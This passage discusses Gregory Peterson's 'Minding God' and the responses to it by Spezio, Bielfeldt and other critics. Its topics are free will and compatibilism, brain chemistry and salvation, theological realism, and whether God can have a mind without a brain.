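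If the spirit depends on the body, a change of spirit is also a bodily change. Peterson discusses Prozac, which raises levels of the neurotransmitter serotonin in the brain. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer described patients on the drug who lost a lifelong shyness and felt "better than well". Peterson acknowledges that these reports are anecdotal but thinks the effect is real. He argues that Augustine should not have dealt with his spiritual crisis by taking a pill, because brain chemistry alone can't remove anguish or set a person's priorities. Yet Augustine's calm after his conversion must also have been a change in his brain.

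Peterson concludes that a full account of salvation has to include brain chemistry without being limited to it. He finds a precedent in the Gospels, where Jesus heals people as well as teaching them. By the same reasoning, if theologians are right about spiritual transformation, a purely psychological account of mental health is incomplete. Bielfeldt doubts that human well-being is a matter of salvation, but Peterson's argument doesn't require the two to be the same, only that whatever God saves is a whole person.

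### Constrained to be free

In 1524 the scholar Desiderius Erasmus attacked Martin Luther's teaching that the human will is in bondage to sin. He asked how God could justly condemn people who could not choose the good. Luther replied that if people could do good by their own power, Christ had died for nothing. He also thought Erasmus's view was harsher, because if some people could reach moral perfection, everyone who failed would be more guilty.

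Peterson thinks Erasmus and Luther were partly talking about different things. Erasmus was mainly asking whether people originate their own choices, while Luther was mainly asking how they could become free from sin, which he believed only God could bring about. Peterson thinks cognitive science shows that people are "constrained to be free", by which he means that the limits of the human brain also make human freedom possible. He does not claim that cognitive science can settle the dispute.

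Brain damage and unwanted moods show that the brain can limit people's freedom. But the brain's particular structure also gives people abilities they would otherwise lack. People are very good at recognizing faces, for example, which helps them form relationships. Language and the ability to think about their own thoughts give them further freedom. In his reply to the critics, Peterson compares the brains of an iguana, a chimpanzee and a human being, each of which lets its owner do different things.

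Peterson rejects the objection that if genes and brain wiring shape what people do, then the brain makes the choices instead of the person. He answers that this wrongly treats the person and the brain as two things. He imagines a follower of Descartes complaining that he isn't free because his soul determines all his actions. The complaint makes no sense, because on Descartes's view the man is his soul.

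Peterson also rejects the idea that the environment determines behavior, because people with different histories and personalities respond differently to the same situation. This refutes the behaviorists but not determinism, since a determinist can count history and personality among the causes.

Peterson therefore distinguishes two kinds of freedom. In the reply, he defines metaphysical freedom as the freedom of an action that is neither determined, nor random, nor a mixture of the two. He says nobody knows what such an action would be, and that defenders of this freedom have to appeal to mysticism or treat it as a brute fact. He prefers to begin with empirical freedom, the ordinary experience of acting because one consciously wills to.

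### Spezio's objection

Spezio starts from Peterson's description of freedom as the ability to choose between alternatives without coercion (p. 75). Philosophers disagree about whether causes inside a person can count as coercion. Compatibilists say they cannot, so a person can freely make a decision that their own desires and character fully determine. Incompatibilists say that if causes of any kind fully determine a decision, the person is in a sense compelled to make it.

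Spezio then argues that a physicalist has to accept such determination. He says Peterson's belief that new properties emerge in complex systems does not avoid this conclusion, and cites the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who holds that a serious physicalist can't also believe in nonphysical things. If people are wholly physical, and earlier physical causes fix what physical things do, then earlier causes fix every human decision. Because Peterson still calls people free, Spezio concludes that he must be a compatibilist.

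Peterson also hopes for a future in which God transforms human existence. Spezio takes him to mean that causal determination will then end and people will at last be truly free. Spezio calls this position "eschatologically limited compatibilism", after eschatology, the doctrine of the last things, and thinks it creates serious trouble for most Christian theologies. Many Christians explain evil by saying that people chose it, but this explanation is much weaker if causes going back to the creation fixed the choice. Spezio is also not satisfied with the compatibilist argument that people are responsible because the world would have gone differently without them, since that is also true of volcanoes and rivers.

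Spezio has textual support for calling Peterson a compatibilist. He quotes page 97 of the book, where Peterson writes that the structure of the brain "determines" the kind of freedom people have. The version of the chapter that the journal printed alongside Spezio's critique has "enables" instead. Spezio's argument from physicalism is weaker, because a physicalist can believe that some physical events happen by chance. Peterson notes that some do under the dominant interpretations of quantum physics.

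Spezio also seems to misread the hope for the future. The passage he quotes from page 221 is about freedom from sin and the evils of this world. That is the freedom Luther wanted, and a person could have it even if every choice still had a sufficient cause. Peterson does not address this part of the objection in his reply.

### Why quantum physics does not help

Spezio discusses the philosopher Robert Kane, who appeals to quantum chance to defend free will. Kane imagines a businesswoman who sees a mugging in an alley while hurrying to an important meeting. He suggests that her struggle over whether to stop corresponds to quantum uncertainty in her brain, which chaotic processes amplify until it affects what she does.

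Spezio and Peterson both reject this, largely because decoherence ends quantum effects in the brain long before a nerve impulse is over. By Spezio's figures, decoherence is faster even than the opening or closing of a single channel in a nerve cell's membrane, which takes about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁹ seconds, and deliberation takes far longer. He adds that physicists have not ruled out fully deterministic accounts of quantum events.

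Peterson also argues that a random action is no more free than a determined one, and this would hold even if the timing were different. If it were a matter of chance whether the businesswoman stopped, she would not have decided it.

### Spezio's three perspectives

Spezio proposes to keep metaphysical freedom by limiting the authority of scientific explanation. People know human beings in the first person through their own experience, in the second person through relationships, and in the third person as observers. Neuroscientists work in the third person. They set aside the other two perspectives to run controlled experiments, and Spezio thinks they are right to do so. But he argues that they can't use the results to dismiss the experience of choosing, or the way people hold one another responsible, because the experiments left those out.

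He takes this approach from the philosopher William James, who treated experience as more basic than any system of concepts. He also finds a theological model in Karl Barth, who described a human being as the soul of a body and denied that soul and body are two parts. Spezio accepts that people are constrained to be free in a different sense, because some choices close off later ones. Someone who tries heroin once, for example, may be unable to refuse it afterward without medical help.

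Two accounts can differ without contradicting each other. Spezio points out that chemists use two different theories of acids for different purposes. Freedom is a harder case, because if earlier causes made it impossible for the businesswoman to stop, as the third-person account may have it, but she experienced herself as able to stop, then the two accounts disagree about the same event. Spezio can deny that the third-person account shows this impossibility outside the laboratory, but then that denial resolves the disagreement and the three perspectives add little. Peterson is sympathetic to the proposal but worries that it could become an excuse for not looking for agreement where it exists.

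### Whether Peterson can be a compatibilist

In his reply, Peterson accepts that he is a compatibilist and says the question is what kind. His main defense is that a constraint, such as a leg injury, limits what people can do without determining what they will do. He has no wings, but he can still fly in an airplane.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks brain research has shown that people are not free because it has found limits on their freedom. It doesn't answer Spezio, who asks how a person chooses among the options that remain. Peterson's lack of wings does not determine whether he takes the airplane, but his desires, beliefs and brain state might.

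Peterson goes on to say that in some actions the conscious self plays a causal role "not fully determined by antecedent events", and that this sense of freedom is accurate. He makes the absence of full determination part of his description of empirical freedom, so freedom of that kind could not exist in a determined world. Compatibilists defend a freedom that could exist in such a world, although they can consistently believe that determinism is false.

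Peterson's own definitions make the difficulty worse. If earlier events do not fully determine an action, it is random, partly random or metaphysically free. He says that neither full nor partial randomness is enough for freedom, which leaves only the metaphysical freedom he had called a philosophical nonstarter.

Peterson could appeal to deep physicalism and say that some undiscovered principle will explain how a self can cause actions in this way. He comes close to this when he says that a complete science of the mind might not be deterministic, and that the experience of freedom counts against determinism. But that experience is poor evidence. People do not feel most of the causes of their actions, so they can't tell by introspection that an action had no sufficient cause. Peterson's own evidence shows that people can be sincerely wrong about what moves them, as with the patient who laughed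 on command and seemed to know why he was laughing.

Peterson would do better to return to his definition in the adapted chapter, where he says only that people's own decisions shape the self and that the environment does not produce it alone. A compatibilist can accept this definition, which fits the brain research and explains why Damasio's patients are less free than other people, since their decisions no longer express what matters to them. But Spezio would then be right about Peterson's view of this life, and Peterson would still have to answer Erasmus. A human judge can hold people responsible for acting on their own character, but the God of Christian theology also created the causes that formed that character.

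## What theology gains: the critics and Peterson's reply

Spezio's objections concern human freedom. Bielfeldt asks what theologians gain from cognitive science. He asks whether Peterson thinks theological claims are true of some reality, what the new research adds to older arguments against a separate soul, and whether it helps anyone understand how God thinks or acts.

### Whether theological claims describe a reality

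People who call the statement "God is a person" true may mean different things. A realist means that God exists and is a person. A coherentist means that the statement fits into a consistent set of beliefs, and a pragmatist means that it serves people well. Others, such as the theologian George Lindbeck, treat theological statements as rules that guide what believers say elsewhere.

Bielfeldt can't tell whether Peterson's view of theology is realist or pragmatic. Peterson's preference for scientific theology sounds realist, but he defines theology by its concern with meaning and purpose. That sounds pragmatic to Bielfeldt because he thinks meaning depends on people's attitudes toward the facts, not on the facts themselves.

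The choice affects Peterson's image of cognitive science as a lens. For a realist, brain research can be evidence about whether people have a soul that could leave the body. If they don't, part of the tradition was wrong, however comforting the belief was. For a coherentist, a clash between a doctrine and a scientific theory could be resolved by changing either one. Bielfeldt expects that theologians will always give way, and writes that "instead of a lens we have a hammer". He expects the same result if usefulness is the test.

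Peterson replies that he is a realist, and that nearly everyone is in the sense that matters, since few people think the world will end when they die. He distinguishes what truth means, which he takes to be correspondence with reality, from the criteria people use to judge it. Nobody can compare a belief directly with reality, so people have to judge it by how well it fits the data and coheres with other beliefs, how much it explains, how simple it is and whether it leads to new ideas.

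These criteria can conflict. Peterson usually gives more weight to experience than to pure reasoning. He cites the Aristotelians who opposed Copernicus and Galileo with arguments that may have been sound on their own terms but proved wrong about the world.

Peterson uses quarks as an example. Someone who accepts the evidence for quarks can't be absolutely certain of them but still claims that they exist. Similarly, he says, believers act on the promise of resurrection because they judge it to be true. He adds that a belief's usefulness is some evidence for its truth. Some useful beliefs are fictions, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

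Peterson's account explains what a theological claim means better than it explains how to test one. Physicists infer quarks from experiments that could have come out differently, and Peterson names no comparable data for the resurrection. The argument from usefulness is also weaker for religion than for physics, because a religious belief can console people or hold a community together whether or not it is true. Peterson himself lists both among the functions of religious language.

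Peterson has a better answer about meaning and purpose. He argues that a question such as "What is the ultimate nature of the universe?" either has an answer or doesn't, and that people can be mistaken about where they find meaning. He cites Tillich's view that not everything people treat as their ultimate concern really is one. A realist can therefore define theology by its concern with purpose, although an atheist can be just as much a realist and say the universe has none.

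### Whether the influence runs both ways

Peterson denies that cognitive science is a hammer, though he finds it more natural for the sciences to influence theology than the reverse. His resistance to functionalism is a poor example of theologians holding out against the data, because it rests on the problem of consciousness, and many philosophers with no religious commitments resist it for the same reason.

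Paul Lewis, who reviewed the book for the journal *Tradition & Discovery* in 2005, complained that the conversation between theology and cognitive science goes one way and that Peterson rarely criticizes the cognitive sciences on theological grounds. Spezio saw a strong tendency to give cognitive science the last word, or nearly the last word, on human nature.

The chapter on original sin is a better defense of the lens. Lewis reports that Peterson prefers Irenaeus's account of the fall to Augustine's on the basis of evolutionary science. Augustine taught that the first people were created good and fell into sin. Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, thought they were immature and still had to grow. Peterson concludes that human nature is incomplete rather than fallen from an earlier perfection.

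Irenaeus had proposed a version of this idea some two centuries before Augustine wrote, so Peterson did not have to take it from biology, but the research gave him a reason to choose it. The same evidence may still seem destructive to a follower of Augustine, but a realist has to accept that risk, because a claim about the human past can turn out to be false.

### What cognitive science adds

Bielfeldt calls a discipline cognitive if it accepts the computational theory of mind and holds that some kind of hardware carries out the processing. He asks what theologians can do with this. They had heard arguments against a soul separable from the body long before the 1950s. The Australian philosophers who identified mental states with brain states had tied the mind to the brain as firmly as cognitive science does, and behaviorists could also challenge human uniqueness.

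Bielfeldt also doubts that cognitive science protects theologians from reductionism. Peterson finds "little in cognitive science" to support the claim that belief in God is necessarily delusional (p. 187). But Kim has argued that mental states can have effects only if they reduce to the physical states that realize them, and a cognitive scientist could agree with him. Bielfeldt concludes that the philosophical interpretation of the science matters more to theologians than the science itself. His suspicion that Peterson begs the question applies here too, since Peterson favors an interpretation that leaves room for meaning.

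Peterson is reluctant to name a single most important feature, but if pressed, he says that the cognitive sciences together provide a relatively unified account of human nature. This account challenges theological anthropology and also gives it new opportunities. Bielfeldt doubts that human well-being has anything to do with salvation. Peterson responds by asking what people are being saved from, and whether anyone can answer that without an account of what people are.

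Peterson does not address computation or representation in this reply, though Bielfeldt had asked about both. The evidence that helps Peterson most, from split-brain patients, Damasio's patients and chimpanzees, would matter just as much if the computational theory of mind were false. So Bielfeldt is right that the theory itself gives theologians little, but he underrates the rest of the research. A philosopher in 1960 could argue that the mind is the brain, but could not have used Damasio's findings to show that people can lose their emotional attachments and still keep their intelligence. Peterson's claims about freedom and salvation depend on such details.

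In *Humanity and Divinity as Radically Embodied*, the scholar of religion David Nikkel calls *Minding God* a "fine work" but objects that it labels Damasio and the biologist Gerald Edelman functionalists (p. 57). Both men contrast their theories with computer models of the mind. Nikkel argues that a living thing processes information according to its own biological values, whereas a programmer sets a robot's basic values.

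In his reply to Nikkel's paper for a panel on the book, Peterson said that their approach is functionalist because it depends on how matter is organized. He said it is probably computational too, since a Turing machine could probably simulate the brain. Nikkel doubts this because he thinks a machine that works one step at a time would miss the properties of the whole.

Neither argument is convincing. Programs that run one step at a time can reproduce patterns that belong to a whole system, such as traffic jams. But a computer can also simulate a planet's orbit, and that doesn't show that the planet is computing. If Nikkel is right about Damasio, some of Peterson's best evidence falls outside cognitive science as Bielfeldt defines it.

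Bielfeldt also complains that the book leaves out the main topics of Christian doctrine, including the Trinity, the two natures of Christ, justification and the last things. Peterson answers that by this standard Reinhold Niebuhr, a leading American Protestant thinker, might not count as a theologian, because he never wrote a systematic theology. Peterson says he does discuss justification and the last things, and that he left out the Trinity and the two natures of Christ partly for lack of space. He challenges Bielfeldt to speak intelligibly about Christ's embodiment without using scientific concepts of human nature.

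Theologians did so for centuries, though they too relied on the accounts of human nature available to them. Holda's *The Embodied Mind of God* has since used the idea of an embodied mind to propose a model of the mind of Christ.

### How God could have a mind

Christians describe God as someone who loves, plans, judges and forgives. Many have explained this by comparing God and the world with mind and body. In this comparison, an immaterial God acts on the whole universe as an immaterial soul moves a human body. Peterson (1997), in *Minds and Bodies*, pointed out that the comparison is hard to sustain if people have no such soul. He asked where God's brain would be if a mind needs one.

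He found the difficulty in the work of two theologians who had tried to avoid it. Pannenberg described God as an all-encompassing field of spirit, something like a field in physics. He thought human minds arise from this field together with a body and a brain. God has neither a body nor a brain, so it is unclear how God could love or intend anything. Arthur Peacocke held that the human mind emerges from the brain but denied that God emerges from anything. He kept personal language for God because he thought impersonal language would mislead people more.

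Peterson proposed that theologians drop the comparison and borrow Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Kasparov could in principle have predicted Deep Blue's moves from the motion of its electrons, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or from its circuits and software, which he calls the design stance. Either would have taken far too long, so Kasparov treated the machine as a player that wanted to win and had plans to do it. A person can take this intentional stance without deciding whether the machine really wants anything.

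A believer who takes this stance toward God can say literally that God is rational and loving, because God's actions follow that pattern. They don't have to explain what kind of thing produces it.

The intentional stance loses much of its usefulness when it is applied to God. In chess, Kasparov could check his predictions against the next move. Peterson says that describing God this way helps believers explain and predict features of their world, but he gives no prediction that could fail. He mentions arguments from the order of the universe, which might support a designer but would not show that the designer loves anyone. He admits that the stance might be an interim strategy that leaves open whether God "really" loves us, but the kind of realist he describes in his 2004 reply would eventually have to settle that question.

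In the eighth chapter of *Minding God*, Peterson writes that the differences between God's personhood and ours must be "far greater than any analogy" (p. 200). Biology and society make human beings the kind of persons they are, and God depends on neither. Studying people therefore mostly teaches theologians what God is not like, an approach called the *via negativa*, or negative way. Peterson still calls God a person, but he says that there are many modes of personhood and that the language of personhood reaches its limit when applied to God.

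### Whether this leads back to dualism

Bielfeldt thinks Peterson has no good way out. If physical events carry out God's thinking, as the brain carries out ours, those events determine what God thinks, and God depends on the universe. If they don't, God's mind is nonphysical. Bielfeldt dismisses a mixture of the two, because part of God's mind would still be without a body. He then argues that Peterson's emphasis on difference commits him to substance dualism:

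1. God's personhood is wholly unlike human personhood.
2. Cognitive science gives the best understanding of a human person, as a system that processes information through representations and runs on something physical.
3. God's information processing runs on something physical or something nonphysical.
4. Since human personhood has a physical basis and God's personhood is unlike it, God's information processing is nonphysical.
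5. Anyone who holds that it is nonphysical assumes a substance dualism between God and the universe.

The word "wholly" goes beyond the passages Bielfeldt quotes, in which Peterson says only that the differences greatly outweigh the similarities. If some similarities remain, a physical basis could be one of them, so the conclusion does not follow. But if God's personhood is wholly unlike ours, God presumably doesn't process information, because we do.

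Bielfeldt himself gives a reason to doubt that God processes information. He points out in a note that processing takes time, whereas classical theologians held that God thinks of everything in a single eternal thought. He also says that no algorithm could rule God's mind.

A simpler argument avoids these problems. If God is personal, created the physical universe and does not depend on it, then something nonphysical exists. Peterson accepts a categorical distinction between the creator and human beings, so he may have to accept this conclusion. But brain research counts only against dualism about humans, since the effects of brain damage show that human thought depends on the brain but not whether a creator needs one. Peterson could be consistent by limiting his physicalism to created things, although he does not say this in his reply.

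Bielfeldt is more persuasive when he says that theologians have lost a model. Dualists could point to their own minds as an example of something nonphysical acting on the physical world, which physicalists cannot do. Taliaferro, in *Mind and Consciousness*, notes that recent philosophical critics of Christian theology link the credibility of theism to the plausibility of dualism. The loss makes the idea of a bodiless agent harder to explain, though it does not refute belief in God.

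Peterson replies that the comparison with the soul never satisfied him, because it makes God "a soul writ large". He points to other resources in the tradition, noting that the Bible also speaks of God as word and wisdom, that Aquinas limited how literally people should take personal language about God, and that Luther wrote of a hidden God. Peterson affirms that God is personal but says the idea needs more work, and he hesitates to say what part cognitive science will play in it.

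His answer to Bielfeldt's question is therefore close to no. The research may give theologians a reason to avoid attributing human traits to God, but Aquinas denied that God has a body without relying on neuroscience.

Peterson says even less about how God could act in a universe that scientists assume is closed to supernatural intervention, which Bielfeldt considers the central question. Peterson finds Bielfeldt's complaint strange and compares it to faulting a book on medieval history for omitting the American Civil War. Spezio mentions one possible answer in passing, the theologian Robert John Russell's suggestion that God acts through quantum events. Spezio thinks this is consistent with how fast decoherence happens in the brain, even though human beings could not deliberate that fast. The suggestion draws more on physics than on cognitive science. At the end of his reply, Peterson concedes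 that he has not answered either critic sufficiently and says that they asked the right questions.

### Reviews and later collaboration

Reviewers liked the book better as an introduction than as a constructive theology. Lewis praised its clarity, breadth and modesty, and thought Peterson explained the basics of the cognitive sciences and the disagreements within them very well. He assumed that Peterson had oversimplified some matters but called the book a helpful primer. He found the glossary useful and the citation system awkward, and noted that Peterson expects readers to know more about theology than about science.

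Bielfeldt called the book "exceptionally well written" but warned that readers who care about the traditional doctrines would not find it deeply satisfying. Spezio welcomed the book's concern for the rest of nature and agreed that theologians who separate the soul from the body can't seriously engage with cognitive science. Drozdek was more critical, especially of the book's treatment of animal consciousness and the image of God. Reviews also appeared in *Horizons* (2003) and, by George Fisher, in *Interpretation* (2004).

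Some of these readers knew Peterson professionally. Bielfeldt was his colleague, which is a reason to discount his praise a little but not his criticisms. Spezio was at the California Institute of Technology when he wrote his critique, and he later worked with Peterson. The psychologist Warren Brown's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a $320,000 research grant that he shared with Peterson, Spezio and two others from 2007 to 2009, for a project on emotion, awareness and causality in virtue ethics and the neuroscience of decisions.
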